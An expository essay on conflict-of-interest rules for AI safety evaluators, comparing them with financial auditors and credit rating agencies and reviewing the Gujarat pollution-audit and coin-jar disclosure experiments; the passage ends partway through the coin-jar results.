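# Conflict-of-interest rules for organisations that host or coordinate AI safety evaluations

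## What evaluation hosts do and how conflicts of interest arise

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model, or the way a company runs it, could lead to serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods this government body was using in 2024. Automated question sets measure how well a model can coach someone through a dangerous task, for example in chemistry. Agent tests give the model software tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people helped by the model with people who have only internet search or similar tools.

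A developer is the company that builds a model. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation operating it, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines evidence to give assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

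An evaluation's result depends heavily on the tester's judgment. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester wrote poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or left the safeguards switched on. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and the AI Security Institute regards how well any evaluation does this as an open scientific question. A tester who puts less effort into elicitation will tend to find less danger, and readers of the report will seldom be able to tell how much effort the tester made.

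Developers test their own models first and know them best, but they also want to release them. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged internal testing more mature than independent evaluation but still unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers also have their own reasons for letting outsiders in, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), mentions confirming safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise. There is some evidence that outside testing helps in practice, since Brundage and colleagues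 report that UK and US government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. Outside checks are also starting to become a legal requirement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028.

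### Testing, hosting and coordinating

An evaluation host is an organisation that runs, houses or coordinates evaluations. It may do all three, but bias would enter each at a different point.

An evaluator gets access to a model, chooses and applies test methods, and writes up the findings. Usually the evaluator connects remotely, sending inputs and reading outputs. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of the developer's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems to March 2026. In both settings, the weak point is the evaluator's discretion over how hard to test the model and how to word the findings.

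A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets readers compare many models. Its host chooses the questions, keeps the answers secret, decides who may submit a model and how often, and publishes the scores. The US standards agency NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme scores models on blind test data, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety video. A benchmark host could favour a developer just by giving it an early look at the questions or a few extra attempts.

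A coordinator might never test a model itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, writes shared guidance for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, produced AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. Other coordinators might decide which evaluators qualify or who gets which assignment. A distorted rule affects every evaluation that follows it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want any body that designates evaluators not to conduct evaluations itself.

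### What counts as a conflict of interest

The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest in medicine as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. For an evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding. The secondary interest might be money, a career, recognition or a friendship, and most such interests are legitimate. The conflict lies in the circumstances, so it exists even if the secondary interest never affects the evaluator's judgment.

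People with conflicts of interest often reply that outsiders should look at their motives or the quality of their work. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that people relying on a judgment often cannot check it, or can check it only after the damage is done. This argument is fairly strong for AI, where readers of a pre-release report usually cannot repeat the test.

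Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to the committee, undue influence is more likely when the tie is more valuable, longer or closer, and when the person has more discretion. The potential harm is greater when many people rely on the person's judgment and when nobody independent reviews it. AI evaluators currently seem to have a worrying amount of discretion, because their methods are far from standardised.

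Many policies separate actual conflicts from apparent ones, a distinction the National Academies objected to. If a conflict is "actual" only when the secondary interest has distorted the judgment, it is already misconduct, and every conflict short of that gets the milder label. A loose definition of "apparent" also exposes people to accusations based only on suspicion. Accountants use a version of the distinction that avoids most of these problems. The international ethics code from IESBA (2025), the profession's global ethics board, defines independence of mind as judgment free of compromising influences. It defines independence in appearance as avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that someone's objectivity had suffered. Because the third party must be informed, gossip does not create an apparent conflict, but a tie that would trouble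 someone who knew the facts does. An evaluator has to manage both kinds of conflict, since the public can see only the apparent kind.

A personal conflict belongs to an individual, such as a tester who owns shares or hopes for a job. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* defines an institutional conflict as one arising from the financial interests of the organisation itself or of its senior officials, whose private holdings count because they act for the institution. Both kinds of conflict can occur together. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial in 1999, investigators examined the University of Pennsylvania institute behind it. The company that developed the treatment had contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget, and the institute's director had founded the company and kept a stake in it. Institutions have been slow to write rules for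 themselves. In a survey of American medical colleges from around 2008, only 38 percent of respondents had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests.

### Five threats to judgment

IESBA sorts the pressures on an accountant into five threats. Each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest inappropriately influences the judgment. An evaluator earns most of its income from one developer and would put that income at risk with a damaging report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the structural form of this problem, in which dependence on revenue from developers erodes the value of the evaluator's information.
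- Self-review: the assessor does not properly judge earlier work by itself or its colleagues. An evaluator designs a system for monitoring a developer's AI agents and later has to say whether the system works.
- Advocacy: the assessor promotes a client's position to the point of losing objectivity. The head of an evaluator tells legislators that a developer's safety policy should be the national model, then has to report on whether the developer follows it.
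- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic. An embedded evaluator spends a year at the next desk to the team whose work she is assessing.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. A developer's lawyers write to a researcher who has found a way around its safeguards. Researchers who probe models do risk legal threats or the loss of access, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

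### An invented host

Larkfield is an invented nonprofit that runs a benchmark of cyberattack skills and also tests models before release. Corvane is an invented developer.

First, Corvane gives Larkfield free computing credits, which Larkfield uses to run its benchmark on every company's models. This is an institutional conflict and a self-interest threat. Nobody at Larkfield gets richer, but the organisation would have to shrink its programme if the credits stopped. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that small assessors are especially exposed to this kind of dependence. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10 or 15 percent, and they doubt that AI auditors could stay under that limit with so few frontier developers to work for. A limit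 on fees also wouldn't cover the credits unless Larkfield counted them as income.

Next, Corvane asks Larkfield's engineers how to stop its models from writing attack code, and they help. Larkfield now has a dual role, assessing a developer while also serving it. The conflict is again institutional, and the threat is self-review, because any later test of the safeguards will be a test of Larkfield's own advice. The right limit on such help is not obvious, because the AI Security Institute describes outside evaluators both as an independent check and as a "constructive partner" to developers, and telling a developer what broke is part of any useful test. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. Larkfield charged no fee, but the self-review threat is the same. A more workable rule would probably let evaluators report that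 a safeguard failed but not design its replacement.

Larkfield then hires a researcher who used to work at Corvane and still holds its shares. Her conflict is personal, combining self-interest from the shares with some familiarity from her old job. She may be unable to end it quickly, because shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. If she were Larkfield's director, the same shares would also create an institutional conflict.

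Finally, Corvane gives Larkfield two weeks with an unreleased model. The model solves three of the ten hardest tasks, and with better tools it might solve six. The researcher has to decide whether to keep trying, and whether to describe the result as "limited" or "concerning". This is the first judgment that the ties could distort. Stopping and calling the result "limited" would protect the credits, reflect well on the safeguards that Larkfield helped to design, and support the value of her shares. She could defend either choice in good faith, so a check for dishonesty would find nothing. A ban on contingent payment, or pay that depends on the assessor's findings, would not help either, because none of the three ties is a payment for a result.

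### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

The remedies are listed here by how completely each removes a tie. A stronger remedy is not always the better choice, because it usually means giving up more money or expertise.

**Prohibition** forbids the tie or the combination of roles. Larkfield would not be allowed to advise a developer it tests or take credits from one. US law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. With a ban, nobody has to work out whether influence occurred. But a ban covers only the ties its drafters thought of, and a broad one could leave too few evaluators. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past connections to a frontier developer, because so few people have the necessary skills.

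**Separation of functions** lets both activities continue under different people or organisations. Larkfield could put its advisers and its testers under separate managers, but the separation would be weak if both managers answered to a director worried about the credits. Separation between organisations goes further. Under pooled funding, a body that is not itself under assessment collects money from many companies or governments and pays the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a version in which companies must pay fees and a fund administrator also selects and assigns the evaluators. An evaluator's pay then no longer depends on pleasing the developer it assesses. The scheme needs someone with the power to make companies pay, and it does not address the conflict created by a researcher's shares.

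**Recusal** takes a person with a conflict off the work or decision it affects. It works well for the researcher who holds shares. Kalkar and colleagues would apply it to anyone who holds direct equity in the company or whose immediate family does, whereas Brundage and colleagues would forbid such holdings to lead auditors and let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Recusal cannot resolve an institutional conflict, because Larkfield as a whole could only recuse itself by declining the job.

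**A cooling-off period** is a required gap before someone moves between an assessor and a company it assesses. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply in both directions. A gap before joining a developer weakens the incentive to soften findings in the hope of a job there, and a gap after leaving one gives old loyalties time to fade. Cooling-off periods do not address conflicts arising from credits or advice, and they make recruitment harder. Where a long gap would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent developer employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task rather than lead the audit.

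**Disclosure** means telling readers or an overseer about a tie, without necessarily ending it. A disclosure rule normally needs a look-back period, which sets how old a tie can be and still have to be disclosed. Disclosure takes little effort, and the other remedies depend on it, since Larkfield cannot recuse a researcher whose shares it does not know about. The National Academies call it usually necessary but insufficient. A reader who learns about Corvane's credits still does not know how much to discount Larkfield's findings, and experimenters have had to test whether readers discount sensibly at all.

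### Access dependence

Even if Larkfield returns the credits, stops advising and takes the researcher off the project, it still needs Corvane to give it access next time. Access dependence is an evaluator's need to stay on good terms with a developer in order to get access again. Removing the money does not end it, because only Corvane can supply an unreleased Corvane model, while Corvane can turn to another evaluator, or to none, wherever testing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on its findings, the auditor may believe that its continued access does. Government institutes are in a similar position. Taxpayers fund them, but their early access to models has largely depended on developers' consent.

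Developers can also vary how much access they give. Outside evaluators typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A developer could therefore show displeasure without refusing access, by offering one week where it used to offer two, or by withholding the version of the model without safeguards. An ordinary financial disclosure would not reveal this, because no payment is involved. The conflict of interest arises even if the developer intends no pressure, as long as the evaluator can imagine it.

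Developers also have reasons not to drop an evaluator after a critical report. Doing so may look as if they have something to hide, and an evaluator's approval is of little use to them if nobody believes it. These reasons restrain developers only when outsiders know who did the testing, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they use. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights before an assessment begins, which protects the evaluator during the assessment but does not ensure that the developer will invite it back. To ensure continued access, developers would need a duty to admit qualified evaluators whom they do not choose themselves.

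## Rules for financial auditors and credit rating agencies

Financial auditors probably work under the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of any assessors whose clients pay them. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. Investors rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves, but the company pays the auditor. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) always classes this arrangement as a self-interest threat and sometimes as an intimidation threat, although IESBA accepts that investors know about it and tolerate it. Congress wrote the main US rules in 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

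### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Texan energy trader. In October 2001 Enron announced an unexpected charge of more than $500 million against its earnings and cut shareholders' equity by more than $1 billion. The losses came from deals with LJM2, a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created, according to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002). Enron was bankrupt by December.

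Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000. Consulting brought in another $27 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Fox News (2015), drawing on internal documents, reports that Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from the partnership at a meeting in February 2001. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged the risks manageable, and kept the client.

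It is still unclear how far the fees affected the audit. CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive dismissed the idea on television. Its head of auditing told senators that the treatment of one partnership was a professional judgment that turned out to be wrong, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times that there was too little information to decide, but he described the incentive: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its licences. The Washington Times recounts that the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, too late to save the business. The trial was about shredded documents and did not examine whether the fees had affected anyone's judgment.

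In 2000, before Enron collapsed, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed barring firms from auditing and consulting for the same client. Cray's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, a piece critical of the industry, blames the ban's failure on members of Congress who threatened the SEC's funding. The SEC settled for a weaker rule that left most consulting legal but made companies publish what they paid their auditors. Enron therefore disclosed its auditor's consulting fees before it collapsed, but the disclosure did not prevent the failure.

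### The US rules after 2002

The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* turned much of Levitt's proposal into law. A firm that audits a public company may not also keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work, run its internal audit or perform management functions for it. It also may not act as the company's investment banker or lawyer. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the audit committee, which is made up of board members who may not take consulting fees from the company. The act also gave that committee, rather than the company's managers, the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

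Most of these bans aim to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. Under the SEC's independence rule, Rule 2-01 (SEC, 2021), an auditor may do several of the restricted kinds of work for a client, including valuation and bookkeeping, only if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures.

The law also requires an audit's lead and reviewing partners to step down after five years, and the SEC makes them wait another five before they return. The firm can keep the client indefinitely, because Congress commissioned a study of firm rotation but did not require it. Partner rotation may keep partners from becoming too close to the client, but it does not reduce the firm's interest in keeping the fees.

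Under the one-year cooling-off rule, an audit firm may not audit a company if someone who worked on the company's audit within the past year becomes its chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer. The employee may still take the job, but the firm bears the penalty, which gives it a reason to watch its staff. A former employee of the client who joins the audit firm may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client. The largest firms must also require staff to report job negotiations with a client, then take them off the work immediately and review what they have done. This rule seems especially well targeted, since the hope of a job can affect an auditor long before they move.

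The general standard behind the SEC's specific bans is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor cannot be impartial. The SEC considers whether the relationship gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor check its own work, puts the auditor in a management role, or makes the auditor an advocate for the client. A relationship that the drafters did not foresee can therefore still disqualify a firm. Other parts of the rule leave little room for judgment. The firm, the people who work on the audit or can influence it, and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client. The rule also forbids contingent fees and bars firms from paying audit partners bonuses for selling the client other services.

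Strict rules can leave companies with too few auditors to choose from. The SEC loosened Rule 2-01 in 2020 for this reason. Clayton (2020), then the SEC's chairman, explained in *Promoting An Effective Auditor Independence Framework* that ties as minor as student loans were disqualifying firms. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) objected that the SEC had ignored the question of how well firms complied with the existing rules.

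The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 law created, is mainly responsible for enforcing compliance. U.S. law requires firms to register with the board before they audit public companies. Registered firms must report what each client pays them for audit and for other services. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and firms with fewer at least every three years. Inspectors review selected audits, and the board can investigate and discipline firms. Most of the board's funding, $306 million for 2026, comes from a levy on public companies and broker-dealers (SEC, 2026), so inspectors do not depend on fees that the inspected firms have agreed to pay.

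Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), still found significant problems in 23 percent of the 120 files it inspected in 2025, down from 34 percent two years earlier. These figures cover audit quality in general and don't show how many of the problems came from conflicts of interest.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the regulator. US authorities began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before, and penalties fell by 66 percent (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026). Almost all of the PCAOB's penalties came before its chair resigned in July. Her successor plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality-control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The board has also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside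 expert to evaluate those systems (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026). Inspectors are more likely to notice a softened judgment in the file where an auditor made it than in a firm's written procedures, though the new approach may well be cheaper.

### How much income may come from one client

Rule 2-01 does not limit the share of a firm's income that can come from one client, but IESBA's international code does, and national bodies such as ICAEW, the institute of accountants for England and Wales, have adopted its threshold. For "public interest entities", a category that includes listed companies, the threshold is 15 percent of the firm's total fees. A firm above it for two years in a row must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five years, the firm must resign unless a regulator or professional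 body agrees that staying serves the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the work. If the firm stays, an outsider must review each audit. For other clients, the threshold is 30 percent over five years, and the firm must consider an outside review but never has to resign.

If an AI evaluator earned $3 million of its $10 million income from one developer, that developer's share would be 30 percent, twice the limit for a public interest entity. Under that limit, an audit firm with the same share would have to consider an outside review in the second year and give up the client after the fifth. The looser rule would not apply, because it covers only shares above 30 percent.

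Small changes in what counts as income make a large difference. IESBA's staff guidance, *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022), advises firms to count payment in kind, which for an AI evaluator would include free computing credits. The code also compares a client's fees with the firm's total fees, which would leave out the philanthropic grants that may provide much of an evaluator's money.

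| Case | From the developer | Total counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income only | $3m | $10m | 30% |
| With $1m of computing credits added | $4m | $11m | 36% |
| Fees only, if $5m of the $10m is grants | $3m | $5m | 60% |
| Developer's payment cut, other income unchanged | $1.2m | $8.2m | just under 15% |
| Payment unchanged, total income doubled | $3m | $20m | 15% |

Grants should probably count in the total, since an evaluator with steady grants has less to fear from losing a developer's fees. They should not count if the donor has a stake in the developer.

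An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from developers would need at least seven of them to keep each one's share below 15 percent. With so few frontier developers, AI may need a higher threshold, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, or auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI. The exception for a lack of alternative firms would also cover many AI evaluators today, but there is no regulator to confirm that it applied. The code's requirement for outside review before publication looks easier to borrow. So does the duty to disclose that a client has passed the threshold, and the year it first did, if the client does not.

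### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but since the 1970s the issuer of a bond has usually paid. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. It finds that S&P's ratings were lower on average between those years, and that the gap disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. This is fairly direct evidence that who pays an assessor can affect its judgment.

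Issuers can also choose among agencies. Before 2008, banks packaged mortgages and other debts into complex securities that few investors would buy without a high rating. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, collect their preliminary views, and hire only the agency with the most favourable one. Investors never saw the other views. This practice is called rating shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show that it inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make unbiased estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, the most favourable estimate will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too favourable. The problem gets worse as securities become more complex, because the agencies' estimates then differ more.

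Agencies also had discretion of their own. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 securities backed by pools of debt. A leading agency had often departed from its main model in ways that enlarged the top-rated portion, and the securities with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. An AI evaluator makes a similar choice when deciding whether to count a model's partial success on a task.

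After the crisis, lawmakers restricted the conflicts but let issuers keep paying for their ratings. SEC rules bar an agency from rating a security if it advised on the security's structure, and from issuing a rating for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. Banks that arrange complex securities must give other agencies the same information they give the agency they hire, so that rivals can publish unsolicited ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added annual SEC examinations of the agencies. It also requires an agency to review an analyst's recent ratings of a company when the analyst leaves to work there. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who moved to companies they rated tended to inflate those companies' ratings before leaving.

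The EU banned rating agencies from consulting for the companies they rate and made them rotate analysts. From 2013 it also required issuers of complex securities to hire two agencies, and issuers of one especially opaque type to change agencies periodically. At the request of the US Congress, the SEC studied a more radical change, in which a public body would assign agencies to complex securities, but never adopted it.

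Research on whether the reforms improved ratings is discouraging. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that US corporate bond ratings became lower but not more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Rating Agencies*, found a similar shift towards caution in Europe. The agencies seem to have protected themselves from blame for generous ratings rather than worked harder to make ratings accurate. AI evaluators might do the same if regulators punished them only for missing a danger, and a developer would learn little from an evaluator that called every model concerning.

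### Applying the rules to AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues would apply most of the rules for financial auditors to AI auditors. They want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, cooling-off periods, restrictions on non-audit services, and disclosure of any financial or advisory ties. Auditors would have to justify any departure from these practices and disclose it prominently. Lead auditors might sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing and would make it riskier for someone without a conflict to sign off on work done by someone with one. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper endorses no particular way of paying auditors but calls for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives such as pooled funding.

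Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that these rules would bind, including the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors have an interest in keeping the rules workable and in creating demand for audits. The lead author's institute, AVERI, has less of a stake because, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, it does not perform audits.

Registers and disclosure would be the easiest to adopt, because evaluators could start immediately without a regulator, and AEF-1 already asks them to disclose financial dependence. Enron is a reason to go further, but the other proposals face four difficulties.

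The most obvious difficulty is the shortage of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation, including roughly 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. An organisation of that size may have only one person who can lead a given kind of test. US audit law exempts firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five public-company clients from partner rotation, as long as the PCAOB reviews the affected audits at least every three years. Small AI evaluators could have a similar exemption, with a rival evaluator doing the review until an official inspector exists. The cooling-off rule covers only the client's top executive and financial jobs. An AI version could cover the people who run a developer's safety testing or approve its releases, leaving other staff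 free to move.

A shortage of evaluators also makes enforcement harder. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. If there were only a handful of competent AI evaluators, a regulator would hesitate to shut one down, and the evaluators would know it. Fines, or a bar on testing a particular developer, would be more credible threats.

Many AI experts hold shares in developers, often from earlier jobs. Rule 2-01 gives an auditor who inherits a client's shares 30 days to sell them, which would be little use to someone with shares in a private company. The rule's limits on who must not own shares are more helpful. They cover people who work on an audit or can influence it, not everyone at the firm, so an evaluator could employ someone who owns shares in one developer and keep them away from that developer's evaluation. In an office of 20 people, though,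 colleagues would find it difficult to keep the evaluation entirely separate from that person. Index funds are a smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues leave the details of such indirect holdings for later work, and the SEC already allows auditors to own up to 5 percent of a diversified fund that invests in a client.

The lack of a licensing body is probably the most serious obstacle. Audit rules work because a public company needs an audit that the SEC will accept. An auditor's lack of independence is therefore a problem for the company too, and both have a reason to check for it. A developer that voluntarily commissions an AI evaluation faces no such consequence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access,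 which would catch lax testing that a list of the auditor's ties would not reveal. To prevent capture, they would give the body several sources of funding, include many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let more than one government appoint them. Another possible model is the EU's notified bodies, which are private assessors that governments designate to certify certain products. The fall in US enforcement in 2025 suggests that even a well-funded regulator can become much less active within a year.

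Finally, evaluators and developers often work out their methods together. Brundage and colleagues report that outside experts, at OpenAI's request, commented on drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an openly released model, and recommended changes. If the same experts later judged whether OpenAI's risk assessments were sound, they would face a self-review threat. An accounting firm that designed a client's financial systems would be in the same position, and Sarbanes-Oxley forbids it to audit that client. But financial auditors can stay out of such work because other bodies have already written the accounting standards, whereas AI has no generally accepted criteria for a sufficient test. A complete ban on joint work would probably slow improvements to the tests.

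The SEC's test for valuation work offers a compromise in which an evaluator could help a developer build a method as long as someone else assessed the results. If no one else is available, the report could identify which parts of the method the developer helped design. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor fixes the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. That would limit an evaluator's freedom to reinterpret an awkward finding, but it would not correct a test that was too easy.

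## Experiments on who pays the auditor and on disclosure

Most studies of auditors and rating agencies observe existing markets, so it is often hard to tell whether a rule or something else changed an assessor's judgment. Experiments reduce this problem by randomly assigning participants to different rules. A field experiment in India tested a change in who chooses and pays the auditor, and laboratory experiments in the United States tested disclosure.

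### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

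Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

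The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- Random assignment: the researchers chose an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: a common pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
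- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning the plant.
- Accuracy bonuses, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56 percent of the re-check readings were. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulate matter (soot and dust), 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit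 and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms (15 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

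About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. The reduction came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contribute a lot to it. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

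It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test them separately. They also expected some of the changes to achieve little alone. If a pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, plants could pick lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody re-checked their work, a plant could undo the benefit with a bribe. Even with re-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants kept choosing their auditors.

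The bonuses started a year later than the other changes, so there is some separate evidence on their effect. When they began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This comparison is not randomised, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could have contributed. There is no similar estimate for central payment, the change that most resembles the proposals for AI.

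### What an AI version would need

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings, whereas an AI evaluator with a conflict of interest is more likely to stop testing early or describe its findings too mildly. A re-check would be less likely to expose either.

Re-checks would also be harder to interpret. Two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two AI evaluators may get different results because one is better at elicitation. If the second evaluator gets a model to complete an attack that the first evaluator's tests missed, the first tests were too weak, but a second evaluator finding less is very little evidence about the first. A bonus for matching the re-check might therefore push evaluators towards the same conventional tests. A flat fee, with any large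 discrepancy published, looks safer to both methodical and unconventional testers. The developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available and give both teams the same access.

Random assignment and a fee set in advance would be easier to copy for AI safety evaluations. The fee would probably have to be higher than what evaluators charge now, since the pool in the Gujarat experiment paid nearly twice the market price for an audit. That money was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could make the plants pay.

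### The coin-jar experiment

Changing who pays is expensive and meets resistance, so policymakers usually start with disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosure affects both advisers and the people they advise.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that the participants were 147 students, divided into advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and earned up to $5 for a guess close to the truth. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and then sent the estimators a suggested value.

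In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and a note disclosed this to the estimator. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. This conflict was hidden from estimators in one of the two groups and disclosed in the other, in a note in large bold type directly under the advice. Advisers also recorded a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they said.

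| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
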